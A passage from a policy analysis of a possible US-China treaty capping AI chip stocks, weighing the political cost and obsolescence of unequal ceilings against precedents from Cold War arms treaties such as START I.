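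The main drawback is political. The Senate objected in 1972 to a Soviet lead of 38 per cent in launchers, and here China would have more than three times as many chips as the United States. An American president could reply that the two countries' computing power was about equal, but would then have to publicly defend the weights that the negotiators had kept out of the treaty.

Unequal ceilings also go out of date as soon as the types change. If the United States replaced its 425,000 B200s with Rubins, it would have 3.8 million H100-equivalents under the same ceiling. The parties would have to keep the freeze or lower the American ceiling as American chips improved. START I set its reductions in advance, allowing 2,100 missiles and bombers after three years, 1,900 after five and 1,600 after seven. China would probably want a similar timetable in the original treaty, because the United States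 would gain from every delay if the parties left each step to later talks.
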